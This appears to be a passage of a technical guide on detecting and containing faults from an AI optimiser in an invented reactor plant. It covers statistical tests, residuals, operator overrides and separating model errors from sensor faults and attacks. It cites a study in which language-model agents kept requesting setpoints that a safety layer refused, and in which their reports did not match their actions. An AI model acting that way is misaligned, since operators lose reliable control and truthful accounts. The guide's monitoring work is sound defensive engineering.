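Other loops can hide a bad setpoint by cancelling its effects. Suppose the invented plant also cools the product after the reactor, and a PID controller holds the cooler's outlet at 40 °C. As the reactor warms, that controller opens the cooling-water valve further. If the valve starts 40% open and opens 3 percentage points more each minute, the outlet stays at 40 °C for 20 minutes. Then the valve is fully open, and the outlet temperature climbs because the cooler has no spare capacity.

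An operator watching the outlet temperature would have had no warning, but after 10 minutes the valve was already 70% open. Engineers should therefore put alarms on valve positions as well as on the temperatures the valves control. The valve alarms will sometimes sound for harmless reasons, such as warm cooling water in summer.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A model is most reliable on inputs that resemble its training data. CISA and its partners attribute model drift to new data that the training data do not represent. Checking each input against its usual range can catch some unfamiliar inputs, but it misses unusual combinations of values that are each within range.

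Principal-component analysis, a standard statistical method, covers the combinations. Engineers rescale each variable in the training data to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. They then find the few directions along which the data vary most, which are the principal components. For each new set of inputs *x*, they calculate two numbers:

*T*² = Σ *t*ᵢ²/λᵢ

SPE = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

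Here *t*ᵢ is the position of the new inputs along component *i*, and λᵢ is the variance of the training data along that component. The sum covers only the components the engineers keep, and *x̂* is the closest match to *x* that those components can produce. *T*² therefore measures how extreme the inputs are along familiar patterns, and the squared prediction error (SPE) measures how far they depart from those patterns.

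Two of the reactor's inputs, feed flow and jacket temperature, are enough to show the difference. Cold feed cools the contents, so the jacket normally runs hotter when the feed flow is higher. Suppose their correlation is 0.9, and the engineers keep one component, in which both rise together. If the data follow a normal distribution, 99% of ordinary readings have a *T*² below about 6.6 and an SPE below about 0.66.

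| New inputs (invented) | *T*² | SPE |
|---|---|---|
| Feed flow and jacket temperature both 3 standard deviations above average | 9.5 | 0 |
| Feed flow 1.5 above average, jacket temperature 1.5 below | 0 | 4.5 |

The top row might come from an unusually busy day, with the reactor behaving normally at a higher load than the training data cover. In the bottom row, neither value is unusual by itself, but the combination almost never occurs in the training data. A new feedstock that gives off more heat as it reacts could produce this combination, because the contents would need less heat from the jacket. A change like that could lead the optimiser to choose bad setpoints.

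Neither number measures whether the model's output is right. If a software update introduces an error, the optimiser can write bad setpoints from ordinary inputs. A feedstock property that no instrument measures may also leave both numbers low. A frozen data feed keeps them low too, since the last good reading looks like the training data. Engineers need a separate check for too little variation. A working thermometer's readings vary slightly, so ten identical readings in a row might justify an alert.

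The tests also produce false alarms by design. With a 99% limit and one reading a minute, each test exceeds its limit on about 14 of the 1,440 minutes in a normal day. A plant could alert staff only after ten consecutive readings above the limit. Even then, an unfamiliar input is a reason to check the model's outputs more closely, but it is seldom enough to justify switching the model off.

### Outputs at a limit, oscillation and disagreement

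Some output checks work even for a model that has no write access. CISA and its partners give the example of using statistical process control to detect outliers in the downtime predicted by a predictive-maintenance system. If such a model usually predicts that a pump can run for another 60 to 90 days and suddenly predicts three days, an engineer should check the model before dismantling the pump.

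For a model with write access, refused commands are useful evidence. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes 14 live runs in which agents based on language models adjusted setpoints on an industrial plant. Their task was to bring either a dew point or the temperature of a chamber into a target band. Every command had to pass through a safety layer, which refused 25 of the 61 it received:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
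|---|---|
| The setpoint was not allowed for that run | 15 |
| The total change exceeded its limit | 9 |
| A single step was too large | 1 |

The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs despite a refusal rate of 41%. Eleven of the refusals concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the agents were not allowed to change, although the plant's knowledge base advises adjusting it together with the supply-air setpoint. Those refusals probably came from a conflict between the advice and the permissions. An alarm based only on the number of refusals would have sounded repeatedly during runs that were going well.

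The nine refusals for total change are more relevant to the reactor, where the optimiser has a step limit but no limit on total change, so the reactor's rules would have allowed commands like those nine. In one temperature run, an agent kept requesting changes after reaching the total limit, and the run ended after five consecutive refusals. A plant could also stop its optimiser after five consecutive refusals, because repeated requests against the same limit are harder to explain as a stray command.

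The fault on the reactor would not cause any refusals before the trip, because every setpoint stays within the optimiser's limits. If the optimiser rarely makes five maximum steps in the same direction, engineers can set an alert for the fifth. In this fault, the alert would come at minute 5, when the contents are at 82.5 °C. It would miss a slow drift, in which each step might be only a few hundredths of a degree.

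Oscillation takes longer to recognise. If a vessel takes ten minutes to respond, one full temperature swing might last half an hour or more, and a single swing could have an ordinary cause. Engineers can measure each successive peak and trough. If the swings grow, for example from 1 °C to 1.5 °C and then to 2.2 °C, the optimiser is probably making the disturbance worse. Swings that stay the same size may not cause a trip, but they still wear out valves and can spoil the product.

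Another check runs a deterministic controller in shadow mode, on live data but without letting its output reach the process, and compares that output with the optimiser's. The fallback PID controller is the obvious choice for the reactor. Suppose it lowers the jacket setpoint by 2 °C for every 1 °C that the contents are above target, ignoring its integral and derivative terms. Three minutes into the fault, the contents are at 81.5 °C. The PID controller would set the jacket to 82 °C, while the optimiser has set it to 88 °C. The 6 °C gap is large, and the two controllers are moving the setpoint in opposite directions.

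The integral term complicates this comparison because, in shadow mode, it keeps adding up an error that the PID controller cannot correct. The controller's output can therefore drift far from the optimiser's even while the reactor runs well. Engineers can reset the accumulated sum at intervals to match the setpoint in use.

The plant bought the optimiser because it behaves differently from a PID controller, so an alarm on any disagreement between the two would sound during healthy but unfamiliar behaviour, like the valve movements that worried operators at Yokkaichi. The alarm threshold should be based on several months of normal disagreement. The direction of a disagreement is more informative than its size, because the optimiser has few good reasons to keep adding heat to a reactor that is already too hot. It may be preparing for a surge of cold feed, which an operator can check on the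 flow meter.

Shadow mode also can't reveal a bad thermometer, because both controllers read it.

### Adding up small deviations from the target

The most direct sign of trouble is that the process is moving away from its target. The control residual *r* is the measured process value minus that target, so for the reactor it is the temperature of the contents minus 80 °C. An alarm on *r* alone has to allow for ordinary scatter, which makes it slow to respond to a small but persistent error.

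A cumulative-sum test adds up the deviations over time:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *r*(*t*)/σ − *k*)

The sum *S* starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a threshold *h*. The scatter σ is the standard deviation of the residual in normal operation, here 0.2 °C. Subtracting the allowance *k*, here 0.5, every minute tends to bring the sum back to zero when the residual varies only randomly. A persistent rise in temperature adds more than the allowance removes.

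For the 0.5 °C-a-minute fault, with one sample a minute and no noise, the sum grows quickly:

| Minute | Contents | *r*/σ | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5 °C | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 81.0 °C | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 81.5 °C | 7.5 | 13.5 |

With *h* = 5, the alarm sounds at minute 2. With *h* = 10, it sounds at minute 3.

If the contents warm by only 0.02 °C a minute, the allowance cancels the whole deviation for the first five minutes and the sum stays at zero. The sum then grows by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on each minute, reaching 5.5 at minute 15 and 10.5 at minute 19. At minute 19 the contents are only 0.38 °C above target, which an operator would be unlikely to notice on a screen. The high-temperature alarm at 88 °C would take 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours, to sound, and the product might be ruined by then. In practice, noise would shift the detection times, especially for the slow drift.

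The earlier warning matters most for the fast fault. If the drill team had received a cumulative-sum alarm at minute 3 and taken the same six minutes to decide and transfer control, the contents would have reached 84.5 °C by the transfer. With the same 1.5 °C rise during stabilisation, they would have peaked at 86 °C instead of 92.5 °C, and not even the high-temperature alarm would have sounded.

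The test needs a steady target. During start-up the contents are far below 80 °C, so a version of the test that checks for cooling would trigger an alarm immediately. Engineers have to suspend it until the reactor settles, which leaves it unavailable when the optimiser may be working from unfamiliar inputs.

The control residual also depends on the thermometer. If the thermometer drifts low, the optimiser adds heat to hold the reading at 80 °C, so the control residual stays near zero while the contents overheat. The plant residual can catch this, because it is the measured process value minus the value a physical model predicts from the commands actually sent. A hotter jacket should produce hotter contents, so a reading that stays at 80 °C falls below the prediction. Comparing the two residuals also helps to find the cause after an alarm.

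However, a plant residual is only as accurate as its physical model. Once scale has forced the jacket up to 90 °C, a calculation that still assumes a clean jacket would predict contents at 85 °C, giving a residual of −5 °C even if the thermometer is accurate. That alarm would be useful to the maintenance team but would mislead anyone who took it for a sensor fault.

### The price in false alarms

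A lower threshold catches faults sooner but also gives more false alarms. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund estimates the average number of samples between them:

(exp(2*kb*) − 2*kb* − 1) / (2*k*²), where *b* = *h* + 1.166

With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, this gives about 938 samples between false alarms, or one false alarm every 15.6 hours at one sample a minute. With *h* = 10, it gives about 141,000 samples, or one false alarm every 98 days.

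| Alarm | Detects 0.5 °C a minute | Detects 0.02 °C a minute | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum, *h* = 5 | 2 min | 15 min | 15.6 hours |
| Cumulative sum, *h* = 10 | 3 min | 19 min | 98 days |
| Temperature of 88 °C | 16 min | 400 min | Almost never from noise |

Doubling the threshold delays detection of the fast fault by one minute and of the slow one by four, but it makes false alarms about 150 times rarer because the time between them grows exponentially with the threshold. For this reactor, *h* = 10 is the better choice.

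CISA and its partners ask plants to compare the number of false positives with the base rate of true positives. Suppose, for illustration, that the model causes one fault a year in the reactor. With *h* = 5, the detector would raise about 560 false alarms a year, so only about one alarm in 560 would be real. Most people would stop investigating long before they found it. With *h* = 10, the detector would raise about four false alarms a year, and roughly one alarm in five would be real. CISA and its partners also warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error, so an oversensitive detector could cause some of the trouble it was meant to prevent.

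Running more tests also produces more false alarms. Adding a second sum to detect cooling would roughly double them. If a plant ran the *h* = 10 test on 50 independent loops, it would get a false alarm about every two days, even though each loop would average one in 98 days.

### Why real plant data give more false alarms

Siegmund's approximation assumes that each sample is independent of the one before, but successive temperatures in a large vessel are correlated. If a small disturbance leaves the contents 0.3 °C too warm, they will probably still be too warm a minute later. The test then counts the same disturbance repeatedly, and the sum can pass its threshold when there is no fault.

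Correlation between successive samples can make false alarms far more frequent. Suppose that each minute's deviation is half the previous one plus fresh random noise, with the overall scatter still at 0.2 °C. Over a long run, the variance of the summed deviations is then three times what it would be for independent samples. Adjusting the approximation for this gives a false alarm roughly every four hours with *h* = 10, instead of every 98 days. This estimate is rough, but no plausible refinement would restore the 98-day interval. A vessel that takes ten minutes to respond would probably have an even stronger correlation between one minute and the next.

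Engineers have several remedies, each with a drawback. They can sample every ten minutes, which reduces the correlation but delays the detection of a fast fault. They can predict each temperature from the previous ones and run the test on the prediction errors. Those errors are closer to independent, but the predictions may follow much of a slow drift, leaving less of it in the errors to detect. Or they can raise the threshold, which delays detection by a few more minutes.

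Whichever test engineers choose, they should set its alarm threshold from the plant's own records. An engineer can take six months of data from the historian and count how often the test would have raised a false alarm. The engineer first has to remove any periods when the optimiser was already disturbing the process, or the test will treat those disturbances as normal. Six months may miss the hottest week of summer or a rare grade of product, so it is worth repeating the count after the first year.

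A plant can also use two thresholds. When the sum passes the lower one, the system records the event for the optimiser's owner to review the next day. Only the higher one alerts the operator. The alert could read "Reactor above target and rising, optimiser in control, PID fallback available", which describes the problem and the operator's main option. CISA and its partners suggest building this kind of monitoring into the screens operators already use.

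Requiring two signals to agree is another way to reduce false alarms. The reactor's alarm could sound only when the sum passes 5 and the optimiser has raised the jacket setpoint for three minutes in a row. But the optimiser's output depends on the same thermometer as the sum, so the two signals are far from independent, and multiplying their separate false-alarm rates would greatly underestimate the combined false-alarm rate.

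### Operator overrides

Operators sometimes notice what no instrument measures, such as an odd smell, a noisy pump or product that looks wrong. When they switch a model off, change its setpoint or reject its recommendation, their action is evidence about the model. This evidence is especially useful for advisory models. If operators keep rejecting a model's bad recommendations, its errors may never reach the process, and a plant that monitors only temperatures and flows could run a useless model for months without noticing.

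Suppose operators normally overrule the reactor's optimiser twice a week. If overrides are independent events, six or more in one week would happen by chance only about once in 60 weeks, so such a week is worth investigating. But overrides tend to cluster. One cautious operator may make most of them, or several may come from the same planned maintenance job. So each override record should include the shift, the production phase and a brief reason, which the operator can pick from a short list.

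A weekly count of operator overrides can reveal a gradual decline in the optimiser's performance, for example if operators start correcting it every time a certain feedstock arrives. The count is far too slow for a fault that trips the reactor in 30 minutes. A single override during an upset is more urgent, and the next shift should hear about it even if the temperature has returned to normal.

Few overrides could mean that the model works well, or that operators have stopped checking it. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety-critical information that the AI fails to detect. They may also lose the skill to recognise a bad setpoint. A plant could test whether operators are still checking by occasionally including a bad recommendation in simulator exercises and recording who rejects it.

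### Using an AI agent as the monitor

An AI agent that is given all of these signals and asked to report anything unusual may miss a gradual sensor fault. Research Institutes of Sweden (RISE) tested a similar setup in a simulated sawmill, according to the Swedish electronics news site etn.se. The agents had to monitor a timber kiln, diagnose faults and request actions within fixed limits. During the trial, the kiln's moisture sensor gradually began to give wrong readings. None of the tested models identified the fault. The readings led to damage to the simulated timber, and no alarm sounded.

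A gradual sensor fault, such as one in the reactor's thermometer, is hard to detect because each reading looks plausible beside the one before. Joakim Eriksson, who built the RISE simulator, attributes much of an agent's ability to the information its tools give it. The agent also needs context, because 50 °C is normal in a timber kiln but could mean a serious fault in a cooling system. RISE is therefore working on ways to attach descriptions to plant data, including what each sensor measures, where it is, its unit and which values are reasonable.

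Better descriptions would help an agent recognise a reading that is absurd for a kiln. They might help less with a reading that drifts from the true value but stays within the reasonable range, since detecting that drift requires a second measurement or a physical calculation.

The result is a useful warning, but etn.se's account omits the models' names, the number of runs and the details of the design. It also doesn't report whether the agents had another measurement that could have exposed the fault, or whether a conventional test would have found it. Without that information, the trial can't show whether the agents monitored poorly or no one could have found the fault from the same data. The work belongs to a project called OTTO, so more results may follow. Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026) lists what appears to be the same project, coordinated by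 RISE, with SEK 11.82 million in funding and an end date of April 2029.

Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*. They gave each module of a factory its own language-model agent, which could call the module's functions and received live updates on the state of the factory. They report that the agents diagnosed faults in every arrangement they tried, although nobody had programmed any failure-handling logic. These results may be consistent with the RISE trial, because an agent with live updates can easily see that a machine has failed to carry out a command, while a drifting sensor may produce no obvious discrepancy. Success in diagnosing failed commands is therefore weak evidence that an agent will detect sensor drift.

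An agent's own account of events also needs checking. In *Narrow and Deep*, the agents' reports did not always match their actions. The safety layer had an independent record of the commands it refused, and a plant should rely on that kind of record when it conflicts with the agent's account.

For now, a language-model agent is better suited to explaining an alarm than to deciding whether to raise one. When an operator receives a cumulative-sum alert, the agent could gather the recent setpoints, feed changes and overrides. Simpler checks can handle detection. For example, timber gets lighter as it dries, so sawmill staff can weigh sample boards and calculate their moisture content. If the calculated value and the sensor reading steadily diverge, a cumulative sum of the difference will show that something is wrong, even while both values look normal for a kiln.

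## Telling a model failure from a failed sensor, failed equipment or an attack

An alert such as the cumulative-sum alarm shows that the reactor is leaving its target, but not whether the cause is the optimiser, a thermometer, a valve or an intruder. If time is short, the operator should contain the problem before looking for the cause.

### Containment before diagnosis

If the response takes 12 minutes, as in the drill on the invented reactor, an operator who waits for the high-temperature alarm has only 2 minutes to investigate. An alert at minute 3, when the contents are at 81.5 °C, comes 27 minutes before the trip and leaves 15 minutes to investigate. Both cases are at level 4 on the severity grid, so the operator should switch before investigating, especially as heat from the reaction could shorten either estimate. With a drift of 0.02 °C a minute, the trip is about 12 hours away and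 staff can look for the cause first.

Comparing the reactor thermometer with the trip sensor's display takes seconds and is worth doing before any switch to the PID fallback. If they agree, the fallback probably has an accurate temperature to work from. If the thermometer reads lower than the trip sensor, the fallback would keep the contents too hot, so the operator should lower the jacket setpoint by hand, using the trip sensor as a guide.

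The rest of the diagnosis affects which controller staff can trust, whom they call and what they save:

| Cause | Control to rely on | First call | Evidence that is easily lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned error | PID fallback | The optimiser's owner | The optimiser's inputs and internal state |
| Faulty reactor thermometer | Manual jacket setpoint, guided by the trip sensor | Instrument technician | The faulty reading, before anyone recalibrates |
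| Stuck valve | Neither controller, so prepare a shutdown | Maintenance | The valve's position, before anyone frees it |
| Attack | Only controls that the intruder cannot reach | Security team | Login and network records |

Until the cause is clear, staff should try to save everything in the last column. *Everyone Needs AIR* (Vidal, Moradpoor and Maglaras, 2025) found that OT standards stress preserving evidence but don't specify which data to capture during an incident.

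### Reading the two residuals together

Together, the control residual (measured temperature minus target) and the plant residual (measured temperature minus the physical model's prediction) give a quick first indication of the cause. In these invented cases the target is always 80 °C:

| What has happened | Reading | Prediction | Control residual | Plant residual | First suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
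| The optimiser has raised the jacket setpoint for 10 minutes | 85 °C | 85 °C | +5 °C | 0 °C | A wrong command |
| The thermometer has drifted 4 °C low | 80 °C | 84 °C | 0 °C | −4 °C | A drifting measurement that control is hiding |
| The hot-fluid valve has stuck open | 85 °C | 78 °C | +5 °C | +7 °C | Equipment or an unmeasured disturbance |
| The data feed has frozen | 80 °C | 80 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C | Nothing, wrongly |

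When the optimiser sends the wrong command, the physical model receives the same rising setpoints as the jacket and predicts the same warming. The plant residual stays near zero because the plant has followed the command.

With the drifting thermometer, the optimiser's extra heat hides the error from the control residual but not from the plant residual.

With the stuck valve, the optimiser lowers the jacket setpoint to 83 °C, but the jacket stays at 90 °C. The contents are therefore hotter than the target and hotter than the commands should make them.

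The frozen feed shows that two small residuals don't prove the reactor is healthy. A check for readings that never vary is still necessary.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as a large residual. Ideally, a residual is zero in normal operation, but *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) notes that sensor noise and errors in the model make statistical tests necessary. Suppose the standard deviation in normal operation is 0.2 °C for the control residual and 0.5 °C for the plant residual. A limit of three standard deviations would then be 0.6 °C for the control residual and 1.5 °C for the plant residual.

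If the thermometer reading suddenly drops by 4 °C, both residuals are −4 °C at first, which looks like an equipment fault. As the optimiser adds heat, the control residual returns to zero while the plant residual stays at −4 °C. Staff should therefore look at the last half hour of both residuals as well as the latest values.

### What fault-detection theory adds

Control engineers have a well-developed theory for this problem, called fault detection and isolation. Detection establishes that a fault has occurred, and isolation locates it. *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) adds two tasks: estimating the size of the fault over time and identifying its type. Isolation is significantly harder than detection, according to the *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017).

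Investigators can tell two faults apart if some residual responds to one and not to the other, a condition that *Data-driven Residual Generation for Early Fault Detection with Limited Data* (2021) sets out formally. They can use the reactor's two residuals to distinguish a wrong command from a drifting thermometer, but not a stuck valve from a new feedstock that releases more heat, because either of those can make both residuals large.

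If each residual is either large or small, *n* residuals can produce at most 2ⁿ − 1 patterns besides "all small", so adding a third residual to two raises the maximum from three to seven. For the reactor, a useful third residual is the jacket temperature minus its setpoint. It is +7 °C when the valve sticks and near zero with the new feedstock, because the jacket still follows its commands in the second case.

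The theory also helps explain why standard fault detectors can miss a model-caused disruption. They treat the commands as known inputs, and the FDITOOLS guide says that a suitable filter can always remove the effect of those inputs from a residual. This prevents ordinary setpoint changes from causing alarms when engineers are looking for broken equipment, but it also removes the effect of a bad setpoint. Operators who monitor only this kind of residual would see nothing wrong as the optimiser overheated the reactor.

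### When the physical model is out of date

The residual table can mislead if the physical model no longer matches the plant. For example, if the physical model still assumes a clean jacket after the jacket has fouled, it predicts 85 °C on an ordinary day, so the plant residual is already −5 °C.

Suppose the optimiser then starts raising the jacket setpoint by 1 °C a minute. Because the scale has halved the jacket's effect, the contents warm by only 0.25 °C a minute instead of 0.5 °C. After 20 minutes:

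- the thermometer correctly reads 85 °C, so the control residual is +5 °C;
- the physical model predicts 85 + 20 × 0.5 = 95 °C, so the plant residual is −10 °C.

Both residuals are large, so the table indicates an equipment failure. A technician might spend the remaining time looking for a stuck valve when the immediate cause is a wrong command. Subtracting the usual −5 °C doesn't help, because it still leaves a plant residual of −5 °C. The physical model is also wrong about how strongly the contents respond to the jacket, so engineers have to refit it. Until then, the setpoint trend is a better clue, because it shows 20 increases in a row while the contents were too hot.

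This kind of mismatch can make a detector almost useless. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied five anomaly detectors on recordings from three industrial test systems: SWaT (water treatment), WADI (water distribution) and HAI (a testbed that combines real control hardware with simulation). On SWaT, they set an alarm threshold that only 1% of the normal training data exceeded. In later normal operation, four of the detectors exceeded it 78% to 80% of the time, and the fifth exceeded it 1.3% of the time.

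Their workflow, published in August 2026, looks for the reason a detector performs badly. It asks three questions in order:

1. Does the detector's picture of normal operation still fit the plant?
2. If so, do attacks produce residuals that differ from normal ones?
3. If they do, do the scoring rule and alarm threshold make good use of the difference?

All three use a single measure of how unusual the residuals are:

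*e* = ½(*r* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*r* − μ)

Here *r* is the list of residuals at one moment, and μ and Σ are their average and covariance in normal training data. The covariance describes how much the residuals vary and how they move together. With *p* residuals, *e* averages *p*/2 in normal operation. To answer the first question, Shi and colleagues take the median of *e* in each hour, then the median of those hourly values, and divide by *p*/2. They keep the old reference (μ and Σ) if the result is below 3, and investigate whether to update it if the result is above 10.

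They tested this rule on all 15 combinations of detector and dataset. Their score, AUC, is the probability that a random moment during an attack looks more unusual than a random normal moment, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three of the combinations, all using the same detector, had helped to set the limits of 3 and 10, so the last column leaves them out:

| Policy | Average AUC, all 15 | Average AUC, other 12 |
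|---|---|---|
| Never update the reference | 0.751 | 0.759 |
| Always update it | 0.759 | 0.747 |
| Update only where the rule recommends it | 0.809 | 0.805 |

The rule advised against updating for eight combinations, and all eight became worse when updated. Of the seven for which it recommended updating, four improved and three, all on SWaT, became slightly worse. Updating is risky because data recorded during a long attack can end up in the data used to define normal operation, and SWaT contains a ten-hour attack.

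On SWaT, a threshold that followed recent data cut one detector's false alarms from 80.3% of normal moments to 3.3%, and the detector still caught 71.1% of attack moments. It mostly needed a better threshold. With the same change, another detector still raised false alarms in 10.4% of normal moments and caught only 16.4% of attack moments, so its reference needed attention too.

These results support checking the reference before blaming the detector, but the workflow does not identify the cause of an incident. It works on a completed recording, and Shi and colleagues say it does not assign a unique cause to each missed alarm. It also transferred poorly to process faults. In a trial on short batches from a distillation plant, updating improved only 5 of the 17 recordings where the rule recommended it and made 8 worse.

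The reactor example shows why the workflow can't replace fault isolation. With a plant residual of −5 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, *e* is ½ × 10² = 50. Dividing by ½ gives 100, far above 10, so under the rule, the next step would be to investigate an update. The result would be the same if the jacket were clean and the thermometer read 5 °C low. Updating the reference would then include the thermometer's error in normal operation.

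### Four tests for a wrong command

If the residuals point to a wrong command, the next step is to find its source. Staff can run the quickest test first and use each result to help interpret the next.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who wrote the setpoint? | An account other than the optimiser's | Another writer, such as an operator, another program or an intruder |
| 2. Do the model's inputs agree with independent instruments? | No | Bad input, to which the model may have responded as designed |
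| 3. Do the running model's file hash and settings match the approved ones? | No | An altered model |
| 4. Does a quick replay give the same output? | Yes, after the first three tests found nothing | A learned error |
| | No | A fault in the running software, missing internal state or built-in randomness |

The DCS log should show which account changed the jacket setpoint, and staff should compare it with the optimiser's own log. If the optimiser sent 85 °C and the DCS received 95 °C, the gateway between them may be faulty, or someone may have changed the value. A matching account name does not prove that the optimiser made the change, because an intruder could be using stolen credentials, as in NIST's conveyor scenario. The DCS log should therefore record the machine as well as the account.

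Staff compare each input that the optimiser received with a reading from a separate instrument, and check its timestamp. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to validate AI output with alternative sensors, including their own senses. On the reactor, suppose the feed-flow meter reads too high. The optimiser adds heat to offset a surge of cold feed that isn't there, and the contents become too hot. If the physical model doesn't use that meter, the plant residual stays small. The residual table then correctly indicates a wrong command, but doesn't show that a faulty meter caused it.

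Staff compare the model file's hash, a type of checksum, with the one in the inventory, which should be on a different machine from the model. A mismatch could come from an unrecorded update, a change by the vendor or tampering. Staff need to compare the settings separately, because the model file will still match if an engineer has entered a target of 85 °C instead of 80 °C. The program may also still be running an older file that it loaded before someone replaced it on the disk, so staff should check when it last restarted.

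An engineer replays the last ten sets of recorded inputs through the approved model on a separate computer. If the model produces the same rising setpoints, and the first three tests found nothing, the likely cause is a learned error, such as a poor response to a new feedstock. A different output is harder to interpret, because the optimiser may depend on earlier inputs that the short recording leaves out. A full replay can examine those later. With a language model, a difference may mean very little, because engineers usually build randomness into the output, according to CISA and its partners.

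Staff should finish all four tests once the reactor is stable, even if an early one finds a problem. A flow meter can develop a fault in the same week as an unapproved update, and repairing the meter would leave the update in place.

### When a fault and an attack look alike

If the optimiser receives a reactor temperature of 70 °C when the contents are at 80 °C, it adds heat whether the thermometer is broken or someone has falsified the reading. The jacket and contents behave the same way in both cases, so investigators can't tell from the temperatures alone whether the error was deliberate.

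*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for power systems built from many small sources, such as rooftop solar panels and household batteries. The paper explains that an anomaly detector shows that something is abnormal but does not identify the cause. Classifying the cause from physical measurements is also hard because serious failures are rare, which leaves few examples. Analysts in the industry therefore combine the measurements with software records by hand, which is slow.

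Ahsan and colleagues' method automates part of that work. It traces how a measurement passes through the control software to a command, then compares the logged events with patterns typical of faults and attacks. They evaluated it in five case studies, one of which explores how the method can reach the wrong answer. Five cases are enough to show that the approach is feasible, but too few to give an error rate. The same combination of evidence makes sense for the reactor, where temperatures show what happened and logs may show who or what caused it.

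Another way to gather evidence is to calculate the plant residual both beside the plant and at the control station, as *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) proposes. If the two results for the reactor differ, a reading or command may have changed in transit. That narrows the search to the connection, but the cause could be either a faulty gateway or an intruder.

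Without logs, a wrong diagnosis can last for months. In January 2000, the new sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, began losing contact with pumps and raising false alarms. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the council suspected system faults, and its contractor reinstalled and checked the system, but the problems continued. Engineers began logging radio traffic only in early February. On 16 March, after nearly two months of faults, they confirmed that a person was causing them. A major sewage spill occurred ten days later, before police caught the attacker, who had previously worked for the contractor as an engineer.

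Control Global's opinion article *Misguided response to the Norwegian Dam and Oldsmar "cyberattacks"* (2025) warns that people can also easily mistake accidents for attacks. Searching for an intruder who doesn't exist would leave the reactor's faulty optimiser or thermometer unrepaired.

### When to involve the security team

CyOTE, a US Department of Energy programme for investigating anomalies in OT, treats an ordinary reliability failure as the default explanation. Staff start a cybersecurity response if they find enough evidence to reject that explanation. The programme advises organisations to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough, and warns that absolute certainty is rare.

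That default is reasonable for most alarms, but staff don't have to finish an engineering diagnosis before they call security. On the reactor, any of these findings should start a security investigation alongside the engineering one:

- an unknown account or machine wrote the setpoint;
- the model file or its settings changed without a change record;
- a reading changed between the instrument and the optimiser;
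- part of a log is missing, or several unrelated instruments went wrong together.

Weak evidence of an attack can justify an immediate security investigation, because investigating costs little compared with what it could save. At Maroochy, the council spent A$176,000 on the incident and the contractor more than A$500,000. Suppose an immediate investigation could have avoided half of that, about A$338,000, and a needless one costs A$3,000. Investigating would then be worthwhile even if only about one in 110 such incidents turned out to be an attack. The saving and the cost of an investigation are guesses, but they would have to be far off to justify waiting for proof.

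The two teams should agree on who may work on which equipment. Security staff who disconnect the optimiser's server might cut off readings that operators need, and a technician who replaces the thermometer might remove evidence of tampering. One person should approve any action that affects the process or the evidence, except urgent steps to keep the reactor safe.

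## Taking the model out of control and stabilising the process

Once staff suspect the optimiser, they can freeze its last output, narrow its authority, switch to the PID fallback, set the jacket temperature by hand or trip the reactor. The right choice depends on what has failed and how much time remains. In the invented reactor example, freezing the output at minute 3 would contain the fault, but freezing it at minute 16, when the high-temperature alarm sounds, would not prevent a trip.

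### Choosing how to contain the model

| Action | Suits | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the last output | A stalled optimiser on a steady reactor | The last output is the harmful one, or conditions are changing |
| Narrow the model's authority | A doubtful model that has done no harm yet | The right setpoint lies outside the new limits |
| Switch to the PID fallback | A wrong command, with healthy sensors and valves | The fallback reads a faulty thermometer, or its tuning is out of date |
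| Control by hand | A faulty thermometer, with another reading to work from | The process changes faster than a person can follow |
| Trip the reactor | A fault that nothing else will stop in time | A gentler action still has time to work |

Freezing is the quickest action because nothing has to take over. Its result depends entirely on the setpoint it preserves. With a clean jacket, the contents settle about 5 °C cooler than the jacket, so each extra minute of the fault makes the outcome 1 °C worse:

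| Time of freeze | Jacket setpoint held | Contents settle near |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 3 | 88 °C | 83 °C |
| Minute 14 | 99 °C | 94 °C |
| Minute 16 | 101 °C | 96 °C, so the trip acts first |

Minute 14 is the last point at which the operator can freeze the setpoint and keep the reactor 1 °C below the trip temperature. A plan for the operator to hold the setpoint during a risky phase until the supervisor arrives therefore needs a deadline. Freezing works better when the optimiser's server has stalled and the reactor is steady, although the next change in feed flow could make the old setpoint wrong.

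Giving the optimiser less authority keeps some of its benefits while staff investigate. If engineers cut its jacket temperature range from 60–120 °C to 80–90 °C, the reactor contents could settle no hotter than about 85 °C. Halving the permitted step from 1 to 0.5 °C would only delay the trip. Narrow limits can also block a correct setpoint. Once scale build-up requires a 90 °C jacket in normal operation, the new range would leave no room to add heat when cold feed arrives.

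The DCS also has to apply the new limit to the setpoint already in use. If it only rejects new writes, the optimiser's request for 100 °C will fail and the jacket will stay at 99 °C, which has the same effect as freezing the setpoint.

Some designs permanently limit the model's authority. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes a learned agent that adjusts only the parameters of an expert-written operating recipe and its PID controllers, within a range that experts have certified. The agent can still choose poor values, but engineers know the limits on those values in advance.

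Switching to the PID fallback is the usual response to a wrong command. It removes the source of the error and corrects the temperature, which neither freezing the command nor narrowing its allowed range does.

Manual control suits cases where the reactor thermometer is faulty, because the operator can work from the trip sensor's display. Manual control takes steady attention, and some operators may be out of practice. At Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, a pace people can sustain. In a vessel that responds slowly, an impatient operator can cause the same oscillation as a badly fitted optimiser.

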